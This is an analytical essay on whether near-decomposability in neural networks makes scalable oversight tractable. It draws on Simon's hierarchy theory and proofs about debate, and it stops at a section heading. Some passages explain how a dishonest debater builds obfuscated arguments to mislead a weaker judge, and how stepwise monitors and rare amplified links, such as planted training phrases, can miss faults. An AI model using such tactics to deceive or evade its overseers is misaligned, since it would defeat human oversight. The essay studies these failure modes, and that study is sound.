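# Is near-decomposability in trained networks what makes scalable oversight tractable?

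## The question and the ideas it needs

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. A complex system is nearly decomposable if it divides into parts whose components interact strongly within each part and weakly across parts. The conjecture is that people can oversee models more capable than themselves because trained neural networks are nearly decomposable, or that they could do so if the networks had this property.

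When a model writes a program of forty thousand lines, the engineer responsible for it may lack the skill or the time to check it as a whole. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of work could overwhelm human oversight long before models produce work beyond expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. The overseer, meaning the person or weaker model that judges the stronger one, therefore checks parts, such as one function, one step of an argument or one cited figure. This is safe only if a part that looks right on its own is also right in the context of the whole. If an error lies in how two parts combine, the overseer can check and approve each part and still miss the error.

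The economist Herbert Simon described nearly decomposable systems in 1962. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes them as systems in which each subsystem's short-term behaviour is approximately independent of the others', and its long-term behaviour depends on them only in an aggregated way. An apartment block is an everyday example. People within a flat share meals, money and colds, while the flats share a boiler, a stairwell and some noise. You can predict what one family will eat tonight while ignoring the neighbours. To predict whether the hot water will last the winter, you need to know the building's total consumption, but not who showers when.

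### How overseers might keep up

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. A 2016 definition covers only making good use of limited human attention. Five families of methods come up repeatedly.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced *amplification*. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

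*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a scoring function from people's feedback and then training an agent to score well on it. *Recursive reward modelling* extends this by having agents trained this way help people judge the next agent, whose task is harder. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups recursive reward modelling with amplification, since both break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine.

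In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the hope that the debaters will reduce a difficult question step by step to a disagreement small enough for the judge to settle. Theorems about debate depend on exactly how the debaters reduce the question.

In *model-written critique*, a model lists objections to the work under review, so the overseer has to assess specific alleged flaws but doesn't have to find them. Earlier work cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but also become better critics.

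*Monitoring* means watching a model's actions or written reasoning while it works, and flagging or blocking suspicious steps. The monitor can be a person, a program or another model. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), which covers AI-written software, counts this kind of continuous monitoring as part of scalable oversight.

All five, as described, work on the model's outputs, so an overseer can run any of them without looking inside the network. This creates a problem for the conjecture, discussed later in the report.

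### What a trained network is made of

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Its basic unit, the *neuron*, multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier layers. Large networks have billions of weights, which a program sets by *gradient descent*. The program runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The basic procedure does not require the network to form cleanly separated parts.

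Most current language models are transformers, a design whose layers contain two kinds of machinery. *Attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another. Blocks of neurons, called MLPs, then transform the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer $L$ is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

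where $h_0$ encodes the input text and each term is what one layer's heads or neurons contributed. Barez and colleagues count this additive form among the reasons transformers suit analysis of their internals. It can mislead, though. Each term is a function of everything that earlier layers wrote, so a change in layer 3 can alter every term after it. A sum of contributions is not yet a set of weakly linked parts.

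To find out what a part does, researchers use *ablation*, which means disabling the part and seeing which abilities suffer. The strictest version, which neuroscientists developed for studying brain damage, is the double dissociation: losing part A harms one function and spares another, and losing part B does the reverse. The result depends heavily on what the experimenter counts as a part. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained a small network on several cognitive tasks and tried to separate two that had no computation in common. Ablating groups of neurons gave a double dissociation score of 0.00, while ablating directions (weighted combinations of neurons) in the same network gave 0.47. Whether a network can be separated into parts therefore can't be answered without specifying the kind of part.

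### Two things that might come apart

The conjecture conflates two properties. *Internal decomposability* is near-decomposability of the network's computation, meaning that its components form modules whose members interact more with each other than with the rest of the network. *Task decomposability* is the degree to which a task or an argument splits into pieces that an overseer can judge separately and then recombine. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction between decomposition of the problem and decomposition of the solution, and treats all four combinations as possible.

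A network can be decomposable even if the work it produces is not, and vice versa. A network with cleanly separate modules for language, arithmetic and computer protocols might write a hospital's network security plan in which each rule is sound alone but two of them together create a vulnerability. Checking the rules one at a time would miss it. A thoroughly tangled network might write a formal proof, and a simple program could still check each line against the lines it cites, regardless of how the network found the proof.

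Amplification makes the second case likely in practice. Christiano and colleagues say that the decomposition used in training is discarded afterwards, and that the trained model may solve the task in a completely different way, perhaps with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They regard this as a strength, because solving pieces independently is often much less efficient. It is also a reason to expect capable networks to be less separable than the tasks they were trained on.

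*Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter, gives three conditions for a task to split well. It should be possible to keep dividing the task until the pieces are easy, to do each piece without knowing the others, and to assemble the answers into an answer to the original question. The chapter's example is summarising a book by summarising its chapters. This can go wrong with a detective novel, because the summariser of chapter two has no reason to mention the umbrella that matters in chapter thirty. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) call the required assumption the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis. It states that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned with what people want, the complete solution will be too. Their proposal relies on this hypothesis.

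Each kind of decomposability can enter the conjecture at three strengths:

- It is *necessary*: without it, no affordable oversight of a stronger model works.
- It is *sufficient*: given it, a weaker overseer with a realistic budget can do the job.
- It *explains the successes so far*: where oversight has worked, this is why.

The explanatory claim can be true while the other two are false. Calm weather may explain why a particular flight landed smoothly, even though aircraft can also land smoothly in wind and sometimes crash in calm weather.

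Alignment researchers often object that near-decomposability is not sufficient for tractable oversight. An inspector could verify every logic gate in a processor and learn nothing about whether the program running on it is malicious. Even if the parts are small, separate and well understood, nobody understands the whole without also understanding how they combine. A defender can answer that logic gates are the wrong parts to inspect, and that a nearly decomposable system has larger modules with few enough connections for a person to examine. The defender may be right, but the claim then requires modules of the right size and connections an overseer can interpret, which is a much stronger condition than weak coupling.

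### Who connected modular networks with alignment

In June 2018, Daniel Filan, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, posted an argument for building networks that their developers understand (dated by CHAI's notice, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018). Filan made the case more fully in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). Filan wanted developers to be able to tell, before deployment, whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try. Filan argued that behavioural tests would not settle this, because no simulation covers the situations a deployed system will meet. Ideally, training itself would push networks towards transparency with little loss of performance.

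Modularity came up in the discussion under the post. A critic argued that even in the best case, with "nice and modular" networks, the labour of understanding them would grow in proportion to their size. The critic expected worse, doubting that anyone could easily identify human-interpretable modules even where they exist. Filan thought this basically right, and gave it as the reason for researching how to make networks modular and how to find the modules they have. The critic was not won over: linear growth could still leave an understood system costing a hundred times as much as an opaque one. (The hundredfold figure was a guess.)

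Filan also wrote that debate needs transparency tools to work well, so that debaters can tell when their opponents are being deceitful. If that is right, debate splits up the argument but also depends on what people can see inside the network, and internal decomposability matters even to overseers who never inspect the model themselves.

In 2022 a team from AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, studied where modules come from. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery wrote the team's Alignment Forum posts under John Wentworth's mentorship, and McDougall collected them in *Selection Theorems* (2022). A selection theorem, in this usage, states which pressures in evolution or training favour a given structure. The team wanted to know how to measure modularity and what selects for it, partly because it hoped that an agent's goals might have their own module, which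 people could then find and change. One post lists ten experiments for others to run. In another, the team looks for modularity's "true name" because it was not satisfied with the scores then in use.

Filan's programme and the 2022 sequence are both about people who study a network's internals. Neither shows that a weak judge of a debate, or a monitor reading a model's actions, does better when the network is modular. The full claim is a conjecture that combines Simon's theory of complex systems, research on network internals, and proofs and experiments about oversight. No known study tests all of it.

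### What would count for and against it

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. It studies when a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, can be split into smaller components that together can replace it. The components must overlap little, each must be substantially smaller than the whole, and together they must agree with the original on inputs near the boundary between categories, where a small change can alter the classification. Language transformers mostly met this standard, while vision models often failed it. Where a network did split, formal verification of its behaviour scaled better. This supports one step in the argument, that separable components make a network easier to check. However, the study tested a verification procedure on classifiers, which is very different from a person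 judging open-ended work from a stronger model.

A direct test would train pairs of networks to equal ability, one of each pair with a penalty on links between modules. The same overseer, with the same budget, would then look for the same kinds of error in their work, on tasks that split easily and on tasks that do not. If the overseer catches more errors from the separable networks, the internal claim gains support. If only the choice of task makes a difference, it loses. The observations that would sink each version are these:

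| Claim | Internal decomposability | Task decomposability |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Oversight works on a network that stays entangled under every reasonable choice of parts | Oversight works on tasks that nobody can split into separately judged pieces |
| Sufficient | Networks separate cleanly and overseers still miss serious errors | Overseers judge every piece correctly and the whole is still wrong |
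| Explains successes | Success does not vary with measured separability | Success is as common on tasks that resist splitting |

One result weighs against the crudest form of internal necessity, which holds that an overseer must inspect a network's modules. Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. The participants could only talk to the model, but they scored about 10 percentage points higher than it did and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions for each of two tasks, and the assistant was far weaker than current models. The result is also compatible with a subtler version, in which separable modules help even if nobody inspects them. For instance, a fault might stay within one module and so not corrupt the answers a person uses as a cross-check. To test this version,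 researchers would have to measure the network as well as the overseer.

There is less evidence for assessing the explanatory claims than the volume of research suggests. Scalable oversight has so far progressed in limited settings, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

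## Simon's theory of nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that most complex systems consist of parts within parts, because systems built that way form much faster than others. He also argued that people can understand complex systems because they have this structure. The second argument bears directly on oversight. If the first carried over to training, it would give a reason to expect neural networks to have this structure.

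### The watchmakers

Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and Tempus has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but loses only the assembly in hand when interrupted.

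Suppose the chance of an interruption while adding any one part is $p = 0.01$. Simon multiplies three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies. Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption, 100 parts against 5. Tempus also finishes only about 44 attempts in a million, which is $0.99^{1000}$, while Hora finishes nine in ten, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. The estimate is therefore

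$$\frac{1}{111} \times 20 \times 20{,}000 \approx 4{,}000$$

and Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora.

An exact calculation gives about half of that. If every attempt to add a part takes one unit of time, and an interruption destroys the assembly, the expected time to add $n$ parts in an unbroken run is

$$E(n) = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

For Tempus, $E(1000)$ is about 2,316,000. For Hora, $E(10)$ is about 10.57, and 111 such assemblies take about 1,174, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon's shortcut is accurate for Tempus, but it counts five parts for every one of Hora's attempts, which is the number lost in an interrupted attempt. Nine in ten attempts succeed and take ten parts each, so counting them properly almost doubles Hora's time.

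Simon warned against taking the number seriously, and it depends heavily on $p$. With $p = 0.001$, the same formula implies that Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. Hora's advantage depends on frequent interruptions that destroy unfinished work, and gradient descent has no obvious counterpart to them. It adjusts all the weights at once, a half-trained network doesn't fall apart when training stops, and engineers save copies as they go. The parable alone is therefore a poor reason to expect trained networks to be modular, although selection may produce modules under other pressures.

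Simon's other illustration is closer to oversight. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief trying combinations needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500. The dials are equally separate in both safes, but the click lets the thief check one dial without knowing the others. Similarly, an overseer gains little from dividing a task into pieces unless there is a way to tell whether each piece is right.

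### Heat in a building

Near-decomposability combines two of Simon's propositions. In the short run, each component of a system behaves nearly independently of the others, and in the long run, its behavior depends on theirs only in aggregate.

The standard example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. Some hours later, each room has a nearly uniform temperature but the rooms still differ. Some days later, the whole building is at one temperature. Simon's matrix for three rooms gives the rate of heat flow between each pair of cubicles per degree of difference. Its rows and columns stand for three cubicles in room A, two in room B and three in room C, in that order, and a zero means that no heat passes directly:

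$$\left(\begin{array}{ccc|cc|ccc}
0 & 100 & 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\
100 & 0 & 100 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\
0 & 100 & 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \hline
2 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 100 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\
0 & 1 & 2 & 100 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 2 \\ \hline
0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 100 & 0 \\
0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 100 & 0 & 100 \\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 & 100 & 0
\end{array}\right)$$

The large entries all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. The two cubicles in room B are linked most strongly to other rooms, but those links total only 6 for each cubicle, compared with 100 inside the room.

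A smaller building shows where the two time scales come from. Take two rooms with two cubicles each, at temperatures $a_1, a_2$ and $b_1, b_2$. The conductance is 100 inside each room and 1 across each of two links between the rooms, one joining $a_1$ to $b_1$ and the other joining $a_2$ to $b_2$. If every cubicle has a heat capacity of 1, then

$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = 100(a_2 - a_1) + (b_1 - a_1)$$

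and the other three equations follow the same pattern. Let $D$ be the difference between the two rooms' average temperatures, and let $d_A = a_1 - a_2$ and $d_B = b_1 - b_2$ be the differences inside the rooms. Adding and subtracting the four equations gives

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2D, \qquad \frac{d(d_A + d_B)}{dt} = -200\,(d_A + d_B), \qquad \frac{d(d_A - d_B)}{dt} = -202\,(d_A - d_B)$$

The building's overall average never changes, so the four decay rates are 0, 2, 200 and 202. Differences inside rooms decay about 100 times faster than the difference between rooms. When $d_A + d_B$ has shrunk to 1% of its starting value, $D$ is still at more than 95% of its starting value.

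This also explains the word "aggregate" in the second proposition. If the only link between the rooms were the one between $a_1$ and $b_1$, the flow between the rooms would depend on the temperatures of those two cubicles, and the room averages would not be enough to predict it. But mixing inside each room soon brings every cubicle close to its room's average, and from then on the averages are enough.

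### What Ando and Simon proved

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, proved that this behaviour is general. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, restates the result for systems that move at random between states. Let $x(t)$ be the list of probabilities of being in each state at time $t$. It changes by the rule

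$$x(t+1) = x(t)\,Q, \qquad Q = Q^{*} + \varepsilon C$$

where $Q^{*}$ consists of separate blocks with zeros everywhere else, $C$ holds the links between blocks (no entry larger than 1 in size), and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The proof assumes that the rule is linear and stays fixed, and that the eigenvalues of $Q$, which set the decay rates, are all distinct.

For any standard of accuracy, there is some nonzero $\varepsilon$ below which the system behaves in the short run as if the blocks were separate. In the long run, after the weak links have had time to act, the variables inside each block keep nearly the same proportions to one another as they would without those links. Courtois divides the process into four stages: each block moves towards its own equilibrium, each block reaches it, the blocks move together as wholes, and the whole system settles. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the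 third stage starts later, while the time the blocks need to settle internally hardly changes. Hartfiel (1996) later gave another proof of this pattern in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*.

The theorem guarantees that a small enough $\varepsilon$ exists, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular system has one. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the error depends on the coupling between groups, and gave a way to compute estimates to order $\varepsilon^2$. The error also depends on the strength of the coupling within each group. In the two-room building, lowering the conductance inside the rooms from 100 to 2 while leaving the links between them at 1 changes the decay rates to 0, 2, 4 and 6. The rooms no longer settle first, even though the links between them are no stronger than before. According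 to *An Approach for Bounding Reward Measures in Markov Models Using Aggregation*, later bounds by Courtois and Semal require a lot of computation and are tight only for systems that are nearly decomposable or have a related kind of regularity.

Even in this linear theory, weak links can matter a great deal. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, found that the long-run probabilities of such systems are quite sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities, though not arbitrarily so. Suppose a system leaves group A with probability 0.001 per step and leaves group B with the same probability. In the long run, it spends half its time in each. If the probability of leaving A rises to 0.003, the share of time in A falls to a quarter. Someone who understood both groups perfectly but treated the links between them as zero could predict what the system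 does inside A or B, but not how much time it spends in each.

### Why such systems are easier to understand

Simon's argument about comprehension follows from the second proposition. If parts of different subsystems affect each other only in aggregate, an observer can ignore the details of those interactions and lose little. Simon wrote that we can study how two nations interact without studying how each citizen of one interacts with each citizen of the other.

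A hierarchy can greatly reduce the number of interactions an observer has to consider. Among 1,000 parts, there are 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts form a hierarchy like Hora's watch, the observer needs to consider only the 45 pairs inside each of 111 assemblies, which is 4,995 pairs, or a hundredth as many. This is the best theoretical support for the internal version of the conjecture. However, the argument is about the work needed to describe a system, and an overseer also has to decide whether the system is behaving acceptably. The argument also assumes that the observer already knows where the boundaries between assemblies are.

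Simon noted that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, they may "escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behaviour would exceed our memory and computing power. He did not settle whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because they fail to notice the rest. Because of the watchmaker argument, he thought the first explanation was at least half the truth. That argument is weak for trained networks, so there is less reason to doubt the second explanation in their case.

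This selection effect weakens any inference from the networks people understand to networks in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the mechanisms in a network are nearly decomposable, and that researchers explain half of these but only 5% of the rest. About 71% of the explained mechanisms will then be nearly decomposable ($0.10 / 0.14$), and a reader of the published explanations would greatly overestimate how much of the network is. The same could happen with oversight, since people can confirm that it worked only where they can eventually check the answer.

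Researchers can reduce the effect by choosing what to study before they know whether the analysis will succeed, and by reporting failures. They can also use tests of separability that don't require anyone to understand the parts, such as the one Lee and colleagues applied to classifiers.

### Whether the theory carries over to trained networks

Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, separates two properties that Simon's term covers: a structure of strong and weak links, and behaviour that is independent in the short run and aggregated in the long run. For heat flow, the Simon–Ando theorem shows that the structure produces the behaviour. This result does not carry over to a trained network, because the theorem assumes linear dynamics and a system with time to settle. A network's layers are nonlinear, and a forward pass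 (one run from input to output) goes through each layer once and stops.

The nonlinearity may be the lesser problem. Fisher (1963) showed in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* that similar results hold for the long-run behaviour of one class of nonlinear systems. But that class comes from models of prices in a production economy, and there is no obvious reason a transformer should belong to it.

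It is harder to say what corresponds to time in a network. Layers are the natural candidate, because each one adds something to the residual stream, much as each moment adds some heat to a room. But every layer applies different weights, so there is no fixed $Q$, and nothing requires the process to approach an equilibrium. More fundamentally, averages are enough in the building because mixing has erased the differences between cubicles, but a module that erased its details this way might lose the information it was there to compute. If one group of neurons identifies which of forty people in a document signed the contract, later layers need the name, which an average over forty people doesn't provide. Simon's second proposition can therefore fail even where the links between modules are few.

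Layers do have a one-sided version of near-decomposability. Courtois reports that Ando and Fisher extended the theorem to systems in which influence runs freely in one direction and only weakly back. A forward pass is the extreme case, since each layer affects later layers but never earlier ones. An analyst can study the early layers without the late ones, but not the reverse. This is true of every feedforward network, so it can't explain why some would be easier to oversee than others.

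Simon ran into a related difficulty in economics. Most industries depend strongly on only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so Simon had to loosen the definition of near-decomposability to allow for it. The residual stream is similar, because every attention head and MLP reads from it and writes to it.

The steps of an agent resemble time more closely. An agent applies the same weights hundreds or thousands of times, and each step reads what earlier steps produced, so weak interactions can add up. Suppose two compartments of an agent's work, say its plan and its notes on the user, each pass 0.1% of their contents to the other at every step. About 2% of the initial difference between them is gone after 10 steps, and about 86% is gone after 1,000. The compartments would therefore look independent in a short test, even though they would largely mix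 over a long deployment.

Weinberger concludes in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* that, in general, whether two subsystems count as independent depends on the time scale. One of Weinberger's examples is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Over a few seconds, a bucket of water poured into the tub raises the depth, and the extra pressure makes the water drain faster. Once the tub has settled, the outflow equals the inflow from the tap, and the bucket has made no difference. Both descriptions are correct. A monitor that approves an agent's actions one at a time in effect relies on the short-run description, and may miss what builds up over the whole task.

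Training is formally the closest match. Near a minimum of the error, gradient descent approximately follows a linear rule,

$$w_{t+1} - w^{*} = (I - \eta H)(w_t - w^{*})$$

where $w_t$ is the list of weights after step $t$, $w^{*}$ is their value at the minimum, $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the error. If $H$ has strong blocks and weak links between them, groups of weights will learn almost independently at first. This might interest a developer who wants to retrain one ability without disturbing the rest. But it concerns how the network changes during training, and the computation of the finished network could still be entangled.

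### How a weak link can decide an output

Suppose a network approves a request when a final score $y$ is above zero and refuses it otherwise, and that

$$y = m + G\,w\,s$$

Here $m$ is the contribution of the module that normally makes the decision, $s$ is a signal from a second module, $w$ is the strength of the link that carries the signal, and $G$ is the factor by which later layers amplify that signal. Let $m = -0.5$, $s = 1$ and $w = 0.01$. Without amplification ($G = 1$), the score is −0.49 and the network refuses. If each of ten later layers multiplies the signal by 1.6, then $G$ is about 110 and the score is 0.6, so the network approves even though $w$ is still 0.01.

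Heat flow has no such amplification, because temperature differences only shrink, and in the probabilistic version of the theorem no eigenvalue of $Q$ exceeds 1 in magnitude. Networks have no such limit, since most current transformers rescale only the copy of the residual stream that each attention or MLP block reads. The stream itself can therefore grow from layer to layer, and one component can grow faster than the others. Large numbers of weak links can also have a strong effect without any amplification. For example, if 10,000 links of strength 0.01 carry the same signal, they add up to 100.

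Averages hide this problem when the signal is rare. If the second module is active on one input in 10,000, cutting the link changes at most one answer in 10,000, and the two modules look separate on any ordinary benchmark. The coupling ratios that researchers measure in language models are averages, so they could miss such a link. Yet the rare input may be the one the overseer cares about, such as a phrase that an attacker planted in the training data. Lee and colleagues found a related weakness in earlier attempts to split classifiers, which relied mainly on test accuracy. A split can preserve accuracy while changing the network's answers near the boundaries between categories, where $m$ is close to zero, so their test deliberately searches for inputs there.

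A defender can reply that the strength of a link should include its amplification. The link can't change the decision if $|G\,w\,s|$ is smaller than $|m|$ for every possible input, but establishing this is itself a hard verification problem, and near-decomposability was supposed to make verification easier. I think a more modest reply is more practical. If modules have few links as well as weak ones, overseers at least know where to look and can watch each link for unusual signals.

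### Objections from philosophers of science

The philosopher William Wimsatt brought near-decomposability into philosophical discussions of complexity. His *Complexity and Organization* (1972; online 2022) starts from Simon's remark that someone can believe in reduction to parts in principle and still be a holist in practice. Wimsatt distinguished descriptive complexity, in which different ways of dividing a system give parts with different boundaries, from interactional complexity, in which causes cross those boundaries. For instance, an organism's anatomical parts need not coincide with its physiological systems, and a biologist who studies only one set will miss interactions. Neural networks seem to have the same problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) denies that neurons, attention heads or layers are a network's natural parts, and treats how to divide a network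 "at its joints" as an open question. The ablations by Saha and colleagues gave different results for neurons and for directions, so an overseer would have to know which division matters for the fault in question.

Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, studied how life scientists look for mechanisms, typically by splitting a system into parts and then assigning each function to a part. Bechtel and Richardson regard both steps as useful but fallible heuristics, because both assume, sometimes falsely, that nature is decomposable and hierarchic. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that the method doesn't apply at all to systems with strong nonlinear interactions. Schierwagen cites the biologist Richard Levins, who described systems whose parts have evolved together until the parts are no longer obvious. Since gradient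 descent adjusts all of a network's weights together, Levins's description may fit trained networks better than Hora's watch does.

Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, agreed that complex systems need hierarchy but found Simon "a little optimistic" about the connections that cut across it. These connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* raises a similar objection from chaos theory, in which tiny differences in starting conditions lead to very different outcomes. It notes that Simon discussed chaos in the 1996 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* but kept near-decomposability.

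One reply is that a fallible heuristic is still worth using. When a decomposition fails, a biologist learns that the parts interact and can try another. This works less well for oversight, because an overseer who relied on a bad decomposition may already have approved the work. Another reply comes from *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis that defends studying biochemical pathways through isolated parts against Bechtel and Richardson's challenges. It argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in these pathways. If so, people can sometimes explain a system from its parts even though it doesn't meet Simon's definition, which counts against the claim that near-decomposability is necessary.

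## What proofs about debate assume about splitting an argument

The theorems about debate concern task decomposability, and they state more exactly than most work on oversight what a task must be like for splitting it to help a weaker judge. Debaters can split almost any argument a person could follow step by step. But they need a split in which small errors in the pieces cannot easily overturn the conclusion, and some sound arguments may not have one.

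### Recursive debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two models, in which a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form of the game, a debater defends a claim by splitting it into smaller claims that together imply it, and the opponent chooses one of them to dispute next.

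One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The debater has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Two counts that add up to 170 can't both be right, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater has to split that half in turn. After about ten rounds, the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and whether that number is prime.

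Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge with only polynomial time can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Solving these problems without debate may take exponential time. A judge who checks a single submitted answer without a debate can handle only NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class.

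The theorem assumes nothing about how the debaters work inside. Irving and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level, used networks whose structure was unrelated to the tree of possible games. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For example, to dispute a count of primes, the opponent has to know the true count for each half, and the best method the paper cites takes exponential time.

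### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials in which people debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the flaw. Such an *obfuscated argument* is long, depends on nearly all of its steps and contains only a few bad ones. The honest debater can only tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, and the judge can hardly tell the two situations apart.

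*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a large number that is the product of two primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that such a number is composite, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. If the intervals run up to the number's square root, exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but would have to find the factor to know which one. If the honest debater guesses, it has a one in ten chance of choosing the right interval in each round, and a one in a million chance of choosing correctly in all of six rounds.

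The example assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, and nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so we can't tell from their statement whether factoring has become easier.

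Obfuscation does not depend on factoring, however. Barnes and Christiano also give a construction from elementary logic. To defend a false claim $F$, a dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that both sides consider about 50% likely, and claims both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these is false, because the implication fails exactly when $A$ is true. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and one of them is false. The debater needs only a supply of relevant statements that neither side can settle.

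Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support two kinds of argument. Some are short enough that the debaters have the computing power to find a single flaw. Others are robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many flaws. Researchers later developed protocols for both kinds.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debaters to show every step. In the simplest form, one debater writes out a complete computation that leads to the answer, the other names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can always find an error because every step can be inspected, and finding it takes little more work than the computation itself. For a computation of $T$ steps, each debater's work grows as $T \log T$, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

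This blocks the obfuscated argument about primes. To show that no interval contains a factor, the dishonest debater would have to write out a division for every candidate factor, and a large number has far too many candidates to do this.

Human judgements vary, so the 2023 paper also covers judgements that are partly random. One of its examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A debater excludes a study as flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with the estimate. The theorem requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that a small change in the probabilities of the human judgements changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K$ times as much. The number of judgements needed then grows as $K^2$, regardless of the length of the computation.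 With $K = 1$, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Theorists rarely try to keep constant factors small, so a practical version would probably need far fewer.

The main drawback is the length of the written argument. In software, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A model can judge a short argument, but people would need a much longer version, which may be infeasible to write out, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about these protocols. Recursion would let the debaters explore the longer version without writing it all down, but would also bring back obfuscation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) covers a variant with one prover instead of two competing debaters, also for computations that consult human judgement.

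### Prover-estimator debate

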